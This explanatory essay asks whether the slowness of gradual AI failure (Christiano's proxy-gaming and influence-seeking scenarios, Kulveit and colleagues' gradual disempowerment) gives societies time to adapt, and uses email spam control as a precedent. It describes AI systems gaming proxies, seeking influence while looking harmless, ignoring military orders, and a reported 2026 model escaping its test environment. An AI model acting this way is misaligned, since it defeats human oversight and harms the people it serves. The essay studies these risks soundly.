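# Whether the slowness of gradual AI failure gives societies time to adapt

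## What a slow AI failure would look like

Most accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe describe a sudden event, in which a very capable system escapes its makers' control and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Some writers instead describe people handing the running of companies, governments and cultural life to AI systems bit by bit, and losing their influence over these institutions over years or decades. For most of that time, no single event marks the loss. The term *slow failure* covers any loss of human influence to AI systems that follows this pattern. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these slower scenarios, treats them as a recent class, separate from the older stories of sudden takeover.

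One objection to accounts of slow AI failure is that societies would have time to notice a gradual decline and change course. The strength of this objection depends heavily on what goes wrong, and the accounts differ about that. In an influential 2019 account, AI systems cause the decline by pursuing the wrong goals, while a 2025 account allows for a decline in which every system does what its owner asks.

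### Proxies and misaligned AI

Suppose a town wants safer streets. Safety is hard to measure, so the council tracks the number of crimes that residents report to the police each month. That number is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It often works well enough, because residents report fewer burglaries when fewer happen. But the number can also fall without the town becoming safer, for example if the police lengthen the reporting form or leave callers on hold until they give up.

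Now suppose the council buys an AI system to run much of the police's work, and the developers train it to reduce reported crime. This training is a kind of automated trial and error that keeps whatever changes to the system improve its score. If leaving callers on hold reduces reports more easily than catching burglars does, training will favour leaving them on hold, and the score will not penalise it, so the council, which wanted safety, will have bought a system that pursues a low number of reports.

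An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. It need not be malicious, or even faulty in the ordinary sense. The town's system, for example, would perform very well by the only measure its developers gave it.

### Christiano's scenario: getting what you measure

The town is a small example of what Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicts for a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He wrote the essay to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. He assumes that nobody has solved what he calls intent alignment, roughly the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want, and that AI improves gradually enough for people to use it widely before anything goes badly wrong. If progress were much faster, he would expect something closer to the stock image, with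 the same basic problems playing out inside a single AI laboratory.

The first part of the scenario rests on the difference between tasks whose results can be measured quickly and tasks whose results cannot. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever would sway him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has to understand the question, because no quick measurement shows whether the vote helped to create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, Christiano says it is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with life than to help them live well, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources.

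Human institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning, the family of techniques behind modern AI, adds to this advantage because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the one that scores best. People still strongly influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano worries that this kind of reasoning will grow steadily weaker relative to reasoning refined by trial and error, until powerful optimisation towards easily measured goals sets society's direction.

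Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" predicts that people will try to harness the power of AI through proxies for what they want, and describes how several of these proxies will stop tracking the real goal. In this scenario, companies will use profit as a proxy for the value they deliver to customers, but will eventually earn it mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors will own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers will only convince them that they are having an effect. Police forces will reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Lawmakers will pass measures that seem to address real problems, while the public gradually loses the ability to see what those problems are.

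This happens gradually, and for a while people notice when a proxy has failed, improve it, and add rules against specific abuses. For example, the town council discovers that callers are being left on hold and adds waiting times to the score. When complaints then go missing at a later stage, it adds a survey of how safe residents feel. Each repair works for a time but makes the system harder to understand.

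Christiano thinks the repairs eventually become too complex for human reasoning to carry out directly. Fixing the proxies then takes trial and error too, which must also aim at a measurable goal, perhaps one that looks further ahead. The council now has the same problem again, because it relies on a system that scores well at *appearing* to have fixed the police system. Later still, any large attempt at reform runs into the combined effort of millions of automated systems, each pursuing a simple goal that the reform would obstruct. This can happen without any coordination among the systems.

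In the slow failure Christiano describes, there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people vaguely sense that something is off and may back populist reform movements, but these are mostly poorly directed. A state that does slow AI down falls behind the others economically and militarily. Educated people honestly disagree about whether something is wrong, because people are in fact getting richer for a while, and because in the short term the forces taking control look much like corporate lobbying or the familiar problem of getting agents to act in the interests of the people who hired them. Someone could reasonably ask whether the ends AI systems serve are so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In this ending, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people keep some place in the world but lose any real ability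 to influence where it is heading.

### A slow build-up with a sudden end

The second part of Christiano's essay concerns *influence-seeking AI*, meaning AI that tends to preserve and extend its own influence. Developers could create such systems by accident. Training selects for good performance, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Training may therefore fail to distinguish it from a system that simply does its job. Early on, influence-seeking systems are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, but people may never get a warning large enough to provoke a serious response. Meanwhile, dependence on automation grows until society could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have less reason to behave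 well, and a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack may set off a cascade of failures that leaves people with no chance to correct course. Christiano also allows for a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order, find that the automated forces ignore it, and discover that their means of responding have the same defect.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken a society's resilience over time until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's illustration, set in 2040, that event is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which a healthier world might have survived.

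### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and ask what has kept economies, states and cultures serving human beings as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people exert deliberate control through their votes and purchases. Kulveit and colleagues put at least as much weight on a less visible reason, which is that these systems have never been able to function without people.

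A company needs staff, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has a reason to keep them fed and more or less cooperative, because without them he has no revenue and no army. Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment, where "alignment" means that a whole institution tends to produce what people prefer. It is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

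*Gradual disempowerment* is the thesis that replacing human labour and thought step by step removes people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. On this account, people lose influence because machines outcompete them in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship as well as paid work. Small improvements in capability are enough to keep the process going, without any AI system planning a takeover or conspiring with others.

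People have economic influence because firms need them as workers and want them as customers. As firms replace workers with AI, wages make up a smaller share of all income, and what ordinary people want to buy has less effect on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may stay comfortable or even grow richer, so the loss could be mistaken for success for a long time. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get what they need, however wealthy the economy has become.

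The state loses its dependence on citizens in a similar way. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that citizens have a say. Rentier states are a partial precedent, since they draw their revenue from a resource such as oil and so have less need to bargain with the people they govern. AI could also give the same government far more influence over how its citizens think and behave than any government has had before, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against it.

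In culture, AI systems come to make much of the art and provide much of the company that people used to get from one another, so ideas and customs depend less on people to produce them and pass them on. Tom Davidson (2025), in the partly critical response *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, considers one consequence a great point in the paper's favour. Cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once the economy can do without human labour, that limit no longer applies, and a culture could drift towards practices that are bad for its people without the economic damage those practices would once have caused.

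If the damage stayed in one of these areas, people could use the others to repair it. For instance, they might vote for laws that protect human jobs, or make it shameful for a firm to employ no one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the areas are too closely connected for people to rely on this. In the plain-language summary of *Position* (2025), the conference version of their paper, they point out that firms that gain from replacing people have a motive to influence law and public opinion in favour of it, and that their growing wealth gives them the means. If they succeed, they gain more wealth and therefore more influence. Decision-makers at every level also come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose their positions to people who go along with it.

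AI can also worsen faults that institutions already have. Where a market rewards companies for practices that harm their customers, a company that uses AI to optimise better will do more of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the combined losses to be irreversible in practice. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction, because a flourishing human population needs a substantial share of the world's resources and people would no longer have the power to claim it.

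### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

Christiano attributes both parts of the scenario to a failure to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. The systems in the first part pursue proxies, and some of those in the second pursue influence. If developers had solved this problem, the town's police system would have told the council that the reporting figures had become meaningless.

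Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position* that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to stop gradual disempowerment. In a hypothetical case, a haulage company cuts its costs by buying self-driving lorries, and its competitors do the same. The drivers lose their wages, the government moves its taxes from payrolls to fleets, and after some years politicians have little reason to care what former drivers think. Hardly anyone intended this outcome, even though every lorry did what its owner wanted.

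Davidson disputes this. He accepts that people could lose power without any AI system explicitly seeking it, but he thinks the ways this could happen "still rely on AI being misaligned", and he worries about them much less than about AI that does seek power. One argument for his view is that people with wise and faithful AI advisers could ask where a policy or form of government was likely to lead, and reject any that would leave them without power. But good advice might not be enough. Even if an honest adviser warned the haulage company's owner that his whole trade was heading for a bad outcome, the owner would still lose his customers if he were the only one to keep his drivers.

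## The argument that slowness gives time

The *argument from slowness* is that societies would probably correct a slow failure because they would have time to adapt. In the haulage example, the lorry drivers lose their wages over several years and politicians take even longer to lose interest in them, which seems to leave plenty of time to respond. People who agree on little else about AI make some version of this argument.

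### Responding to problems as they emerge

Davidson makes the argument most directly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He compares gradual disempowerment with AI systems seizing power and with a small group of people using AI to stage a coup. In the latter two cases, the danger may become apparent only when it is too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will push hard against any resistance. Preventing a takeover or a coup therefore requires starting early.

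Gradual disempowerment leaves more time to respond. Davidson expects people to understand it much better once it starts, and to respond far more effectively than they could today. They could also use powerful AI to help, provided that it is not severely misaligned. He thinks this condition would hold, because he takes gradual disempowerment to involve fairly mild misalignment, without AI that deliberately sabotages people's efforts. He concludes that this "suggests punting work on this", meaning leaving it until later.

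Davidson also argues that if the process were going to leave every human powerless, everyone, including heads of state and the owners of AI companies, would have an extremely strong reason to stop it. This counts against the most extreme outcome, but much less against the one he finds more plausible, in which a few people keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. In that case, the people best able to change course would have the least reason to do it.

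Davidson calls his notes very rough and says he spent a couple of days on them. His advice to wait also depends partly on how he ranks the risks. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though developers have solved technical alignment, is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. Someone who accepted that guess might work on the other risks first even if a slow failure left no extra time. Davidson also wrote out the best opposing case he could think of and found it "more convincing than I expected", but it did not change his ranking.

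### Institutions that set the pace

Davidson is thinking about a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the idea of superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it. They give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

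Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. A new method can appear overnight, but a firm that wants to benefit from it has to change how its staff work and sometimes how it is organised. Laws and customs may have to change too. On this view, people and institutions can take up AI only as fast as they can adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's effects on society come from its use, so they expect these effects to take decades even if the methods improve very quickly.

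Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests it could use a clue that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this help explain why institutions that make important decisions about individuals, such as decisions based on predictions of criminal risk, still mostly rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

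Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to step in when a dangerous new use appears. In 2010, automated trading seems to have contributed to the Flash Crash, a sudden collapse in US share prices. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. They also point to American industries in which competition once drove down safety standards, such as steamboats, mining, meatpacking and garment manufacturing. Companies in these industries could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents, and they competed by cutting corners until regulation shifted that cost to the companies.

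These are real successes, but the harms were easy to see. Although the technology spread gradually, a boiler exploded, a factory burned, or the market fell in a single afternoon. A slow loss of influence might never produce such sudden evidence that something is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat social media, where AI selects what people see, as a case that turned out differently from aviation and self-driving cars.

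They also dispute that firms will keep handing control to AI. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects firms to tolerate unreliable machines, but it doesn't address the haulage company, where the drivers lost their influence because the lorries worked reliably.

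In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe only what they see as the median outcome. They do not try to look beyond the world they describe, and they leave out military AI. Their case also cannot simply be added to Davidson's, because he relies on help from superintelligent AI, whereas they think control is manageable largely because AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI.

### Dantzig's diet

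Another argument comes from the history of computing. In the late 1940s George Dantzig, a mathematician with the US military, invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently solves problems such as meeting a list of requirements at the lowest cost. The first modern computers arrived at about the same time, so many hopeless problems suddenly became solvable. Dantzig decided to optimise his diet. He collected accurate data, calculated carefully, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed, starting with supper that night.

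The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and tried again, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and went back to a common-sense diet.

The computer had the same fault as the town's police system, because it optimised what Dantzig had written down instead of what he wanted to eat. The argument from precedent is that people usually handle this fault as he did. They try a new method on everything, quickly discover where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. These trials rarely do much damage. For example, computers did not make people forget about love and justice, as someone in 1950 might have feared. People went on caring about both and used computers mainly for problems that computers could help with. Anyone who finds Christiano's scenario plausible should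 therefore explain why AI will be different.

One answer is that early algorithms only gave advice, which people could ignore. Dantzig saw the menu before anyone had bought the vinegar, so he found out that the method did not work with almost no harm done. The town's police system, by contrast, starts putting callers on hold as soon as the council switches it on, and the council finds out later, if at all. Many modern systems have to act in the world before anyone can learn what they will do, and their mistakes are likely to be harder to notice than the vinegar on Dantzig's menu.

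This answer seems right about Dantzig, but it does not cover every precedent. The trading programs of 2010 bought and sold shares without a person approving each trade, and regulators still managed to restrain them. A more general answer is that Christiano's scenario has no real precedent, because it concerns AI that runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it. The same point weakens a related objection from the end of the 2010s, that machine learning was already in wide use without any clear sign of the decline Christiano predicted. AI's economic role was still very small then, so the lack of a clear decline was weak evidence either way.

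### Releasing AI in steps

Some AI developers justify releasing their systems as they go by arguing that this gives society time to adapt. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defends this as a way to avoid a sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI argues that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. They could also work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

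Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeats the case in *Our principles* (2026). He writes that society has to contend with each new level of AI capability, and that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He adds that this is not the company's only safety strategy. He traces the idea back to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing in full in 2019, and now calls that worry misplaced. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, objects to this kind of hindsight. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his argument that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and was reasonable given what people knew at the time. If he is right, the episode supports caution about releasing models as much as it supports releasing them.

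OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) uses the internet as another example of successful adaptation. A whole field of cybersecurity, rather than any single law or company, developed the software, standards and emergency teams that reduced the danger to a level people could live with, and it still has to work to keep it there.

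In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says that people will have a chance to adapt and ordinary policy should work if AI develops like earlier technologies. But it does not expect typical regulation to be able to do much if superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has not seen before.

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's experimental models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work so that society had enough time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too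 Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that these limits could rise as safety measures and human capabilities improve.

On the same day, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore reports that Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. The delay may be useful for that work, but six weeks is very little time to pass a law, let alone reorganise an economy.

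Developers also have a commercial reason to like releasing products, and releasing them in steps does not by itself prevent a slow failure. Each step could be safe and still leave people a little more dependent on AI. OpenAI's leaders seem to recognise at least part of this danger. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that they strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Altman's view that preventing a handover means dealing with competitive pressure and unintended transfers of control.

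### The argument in seven premises

Having time is one thing and using it well is another. The argument from slowness has to get from the first to the second, which takes seven premises:

1. Societies find remedies for harms of this kind, and the remedies keep working.
2. The decline is slow compared with society's response time.
3. People notice the decline while it is happening.
4. They judge it to be a harm.
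5. Those who are able to act against it do so.
6. When they act, they can still change course.
7. They can trust the AI that they use in adapting.

The words "keep working" matter because a remedy can succeed at first and then fail, as the council's repairs to the town's police system did. Email spam is a more encouraging case, since filters mostly kept up as spammers changed their methods.

*Response time* is the time from the start of a harm to a remedy that works, including the time people take to detect the harm, agree on what to do and carry it out. A decline that lasts 30 years leaves enough time if the response takes ten years, but not if it takes 40. The argument still needs its premises about noticing, judging and acting, because any of these steps may never happen, however long the decline lasts.

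People need to judge the decline a harm because "adapt" can mean two things. Adapting *against* a harm means changing technology, law or norms to reduce the harm or its causes. Adapting *to* a harm means changing expectations or preferences, so that the harm feels acceptable while it continues. If the town's residents make the council fix the police system, they have adapted against the harm. If they stop expecting anyone to answer the phone, they have adapted to it, and the fact that they had time doesn't support the argument from slowness.

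The premise about trustworthy AI matters most for Davidson, who expects AI to do much of the responding. A society that could manage without AI would not need this premise. But an official trying to reverse a slow failure in its later stages would probably depend on AI systems to gather the evidence, draft the law and carry it out.

Dantzig's diet passes all these tests, so it is an easy case for the argument. Dantzig found the problem himself, needed nobody else's agreement and could go back to ordinary meals the same evening. He could see the mistake without the computer's help, and nobody was making money from it.

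### Three conclusions

People who say that slowness gives time may mean the weak conclusion that a slow failure is safer than a fast one, the strong conclusion that societies will probably correct a slow failure, or the practical conclusion that work on slow failure can wait. Someone can easily argue for one of these and end up believing another.

The weak conclusion, such as OpenAI's claim that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, needs the least support. It requires only that extra time makes correction more likely, so there must be some chance that all seven premises are true, but that chance need not be high. If AI systems could seize power within a week, societies would have almost no chance to respond, and even a one-in-five chance of correcting a slow failure would be a large improvement.

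Even so, the weak conclusion can fail. A sudden disaster that people survived would be hard to miss, and few would doubt that it was harmful. A slow decline gives people more time but may make them less likely to notice it or object to it. If that effect outweighs the benefit of the extra time, the slow failure is more dangerous than the sudden one.

The strong conclusion is much harder to support, because it requires that all seven premises are likely to hold together. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so correction by this route is slightly less likely than not. For a 90% chance overall, each premise would need a probability of about 98.5%.

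This calculation can mislead, since almost any prediction looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps. Some of the premises also make others more likely. People alarmed by a decline are more likely to act, so the chance of action, given alarm, could be well above 90%. A society might also recover without every premise holding, for example if a better product replaced a harmful one before anyone noticed the harm. The figure shows how much must hold for the strong conclusion to be true, and does not estimate how likely slow failure is to be corrected.

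Davidson's practical conclusion is about when to do the work. The argument for waiting, that people can respond later, relies on all seven premises. People must notice the problem and recognise it as a harm while there is still time to change course. Someone must be willing to act, remedies must exist and keep working, and any AI they rely on must be trustworthy. Waiting also assumes that later work can replace earlier work, which may be false even if the strong conclusion is true. For instance, to show that people have lost influence, researchers may need measurements from before the decline began, which nobody can take afterwards. Societies might then correct a slow failure because some people took those measurements early, against the advice to wait.

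The advice could also be right for a reason that has little to do with slowness. A researcher who can work on only one problem might do more good by preventing an AI takeover, even if nobody is likely to correct a slow failure. Davidson's ranking of the risks supports waiting for this reason, without relying on any of the seven premises. The ranking does rely on his estimate of how unlikely the slow scenarios are, and it gives no reason to expect that someone will deal with those scenarios later.

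## How email spam was brought under control

Email spam is probably the best precedent for the argument from slowness. Spam defences have mostly held even though spammers try to get round every one, a difficulty Dantzig did not face when he took vinegar off his computer's menu. This record bears directly on the first premise, that societies find remedies and the remedies keep working.

Spam exists because sending email costs almost nothing. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compares spam with advertising by post. On its rough figures, a company might pay $250,000 to post a million letters and get about 21,500 responses. The paper cites an estimate of under $80 for sending a million spam messages. At that price a spammer can make money even if hardly anyone buys, and usually does best by sending as much as possible.

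### Blocklists and filters

In the 1990s, as email spread to the general public, people who ran mail servers began to share blocklists, which are lists of computers that have sent spam, so that their servers could refuse mail from those computers. Spammers got round this by infecting home and office computers with malicious software and sending spam from them. They joined the infected computers into *botnets*, networks that a criminal controls from a distance. According to Kanich and colleagues, blocklists that updated in real time drove spammers to create the large modern botnets. Blocking any one computer achieved little once a spammer had thousands to send from.

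Other early defences searched messages for telltale words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe", as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes. Wanted mail sometimes contains these words too, and a journalist who needs press releases would lose the ones that read like advertisements. Spammers also soon started writing "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", which the filters did not recognise.

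In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) argued that spammers could get round any other barrier but always had to deliver their message, so software that could recognise the message would beat them. His program used Bayes' rule of probability to work out, from examples of spam and wanted mail, how strongly each word indicated spam, rather than relying on a list of forbidden words.

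### A Bayesian filter by hand

Suppose 20% of spam contains the word "pills", but only 1% of wanted mail does. Suppose also that a new message is as likely to be spam as not, so the odds before anyone reads it are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule says how to change the odds when the filter finds the word:

odds after = odds before × (share of spam with the word ÷ share of wanted mail with the word)

The word "pills" is 20 times as common in spam as in wanted mail. If spam and wanted mail are equally common, the odds that a message containing the word is spam are 20 to 1, a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. Counting messages gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 wanted ones, 200 spam messages and 10 wanted ones contain the word, and 200 out of 210 is about 95%.

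That isn't good enough for deleting mail, because about one in 21 messages containing the word is wanted. But the filter can also look at other words. If "discount" appears in 10% of spam and 2% of wanted mail, finding it in the message too multiplies the odds of spam by five, to 100 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. This calculation assumes that, within each kind of mail, a message with one word is no more likely to contain the other. Real messages routinely break this assumption, but filters that rely on it are still useful.

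Now the spammer writes "p1lls" and "d1scount". The filter has no counts for either, so if it scores only words it has counts for, the odds go back to 1 to 1 and the message reaches the inbox. Recipients mark it as spam, and the filter adds it to its examples. Before long, "p1lls" might appear in 5% of its spam examples and 0.01% of its wanted mail. The misspelling then multiplies the odds of spam by 500, for a probability of about 99.8%. It is now stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling was, because hardly anyone writes "p1lls" in wanted mail.

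The spammer can also keep the bad words and add innocent ones. Two words that are each ten times as common in wanted mail as in spam would bring odds of 100 to 1 that a message is spam down to even. But it is hard to know which words to add, because a filter trained on one person's mail reflects that person's vocabulary, and a nurse's mail differs from an accountant's.

A year after his proposal, Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers were trying both methods and that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Another programmer reported 99.9% for his own filter. Both men were measuring filters they had written themselves, and only a year had passed, so these figures show that the method could work well but not that it would keep working.

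Spammers adapted again by using software that varied the text of every message. They also sent more, because a spammer who loses 99% of his messages to a filter can make up for it by sending 100 times as many. Kanich and colleagues, who cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day by 2008, thought that years of measures and countermeasures had changed how spammers delivered spam without significantly changing the problem. An observer that year could reasonably have called the effort to control spam a failure.

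### Proving who sent a message, and the law

Email's original design let anyone write any sender's address on a message, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Engineers added three checks in the 2000s and early 2010s:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send mail for it.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) attaches a cryptographic signature to a message, so that the receiving server can check which domain signed it and whether anyone altered the signed parts on the way.
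- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the sender's address that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

A spammer can buy a domain, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and pass every check. Authentication therefore does more against people who pretend to be a bank than against people who openly sell pills. It helps indirectly with ordinary spam, because a mail provider that knows which domain sent a message can keep a record of what that domain sends.

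The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003. It banned false sender information and misleading subject lines, and required advertisers to stop emailing people who opted out, but did not require them to get consent first. The direct marketing industry supported the Act, which overrode much of the stricter state legislation, including a California law that would have required prior consent. Prosecutors won some cases under the Act, but spammers who were already using infected computers to sell counterfeit drugs from abroad had little reason to comply. Spam kept growing for years after the Act took effect.

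### Botnets and banks

The next measures targeted the business behind the messages. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers used its servers to control several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, then climbed back over the following months as spammers found new hosts. In 2011 Microsoft, with help from US marshals, seized the servers that controlled Rustock, one of the biggest botnets of the time. Takedowns like these reduced spam, but spammers could replace what they had lost.

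To find out how spam made money, Kanich and colleagues had joined a botnet called Storm, whose controllers sent instructions to infected computers through intermediate machines. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines to serve as intermediaries. As instructions passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. This let them count visitors without causing anyone to receive more spam.

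Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, Storm sent about 347.6 million of these altered messages advertising an online pharmacy. Receiving mail servers accepted around 82.7 million of them. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the copied site, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, about one for every 12.4 million messages sent. The researchers had disabled the checkout, and a working one might have produced fewer than 28 sales.

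At just under $80 per million messages, the campaign would have cost nearly $28,000 to send, or about $1,000 for each attempted purchase. Anyone paying that price probably could not have made a profit on pills. A botnet's owners could presumably send for much less, but the result suggests that even a modest cost increase might have hurt them. The study covered one botnet for less than a month, and the researchers handled only a small part of its output.

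In the 2011 paper *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for where raising spammers' costs would hurt them most. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, identified the sales organisations behind the sites, and made more than 100 purchases. One Viagra advertisement shows how many businesses a single sale involved. A botnet delivered the message, which linked to a web address registered through a Russian company. A computer in China directed visitors to a website in Brazil, and a server in Turkey took the payment details. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

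Most of these services were easy to replace. A domain name could cost less than a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of infected computers to choose from. Almost 40% of the domains that spam advertised came through a single Russian registrar, but a spammer could easily move to another.

Banks were harder for spammers to replace. In a study by Levchenko and colleagues, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Few banks would knowingly take such customers, and opening a new account required fees, background checks and days or weeks of waiting. During four more months of test orders after the main study, many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain kinds of payment with the banks that served spammers. Test purchases could update the list of those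 banks faster than spammers could open new accounts, which would give defenders an advantage in speed that they usually lacked.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues point out in *Priceless* that nobody could justify the cost of spam campaigns if customers did not buy the goods. Much of the pressure on spammers came from companies whose brands they were counterfeiting. Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, describes how several drug and software companies used data from the researchers' test purchases to complain to Visa. Visa's contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the customer's country, so Visa could warn the merchant's bank and threaten it with fines. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that such complaints might do far more against the trade than the tougher piracy laws legislators were then proposing.

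Spammers' payment processors also adapted to investigators' test purchases. In a talk, McCoy (2016) described how they built systems to reject these purchases while letting real customers through, using ordinary anti-fraud software and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Like spam filters, these systems could make mistakes, and processors risked turning away paying customers.

### What the defenders were protecting

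*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost around $100 for every dollar they collected. The cost includes the time people spent deleting spam and looking for real messages among it, and the extra servers that providers needed. It would have been much higher without the filters firms were already paying for.

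The $20 billion figure is uncertain, and so is what it covers. The New Statesman quotes a passage from the article in which Rao and Reiley give about the same sum as the worldwide cost. The ratio of 100 to 1 makes more sense if the sum is worldwide, because it then compares two worldwide figures. The working-paper version of *The Economics of Spam* puts the ratio at least 100 times higher than the one for pollution from cars, and three times higher than the one for car theft.

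Mail providers and their customers were losing far more to spam than spammers were earning from it, so they could afford to spend far more on stopping it than spammers could on getting it through. Rao and Reiley nevertheless warn that people who propose ways to end spam often forget that spammers will adapt.

### What counts as success

Spam is still a large part of all email. The security company Kaspersky estimated its share at over 80% in 2010, a little over half in 2018, and a little under half through most of the 2020s. But people with accounts at large providers see very little of it. Even in 2008, when Kanich and colleagues had Storm send spam to their own test accounts, Gmail let only about seven in every 100,000 pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. Those figures cover one campaign over a short period, but they help explain how email could become usable while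 the amount of spam remained enormous.

Bringing email spam under control took roughly 15 years, counting from the mid-1990s, when spam became a common nuisance, to about 2010, when email had become comfortable for most users. Both dates are approximate. In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. He was right that the problem would ease, but much too optimistic about how soon.

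Some of the crime also moved to more targeted fraud and to social media. In *business email compromise*, a criminal pretends to be someone's manager or supplier and asks for a payment. The message may go to one person, contain no link and use only ordinary words, which gives a filter much less evidence than a mass mailing about pills. Reported losses from this kind of fraud were about $2.8 billion in 2024, according to the FBI. On social media, researchers spent about $5,000 on some 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, and used what they learned to help Twitter find and suspend millions more. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts they bought had already stopped working when they arrived, but two weeks later that share had fallen to half.

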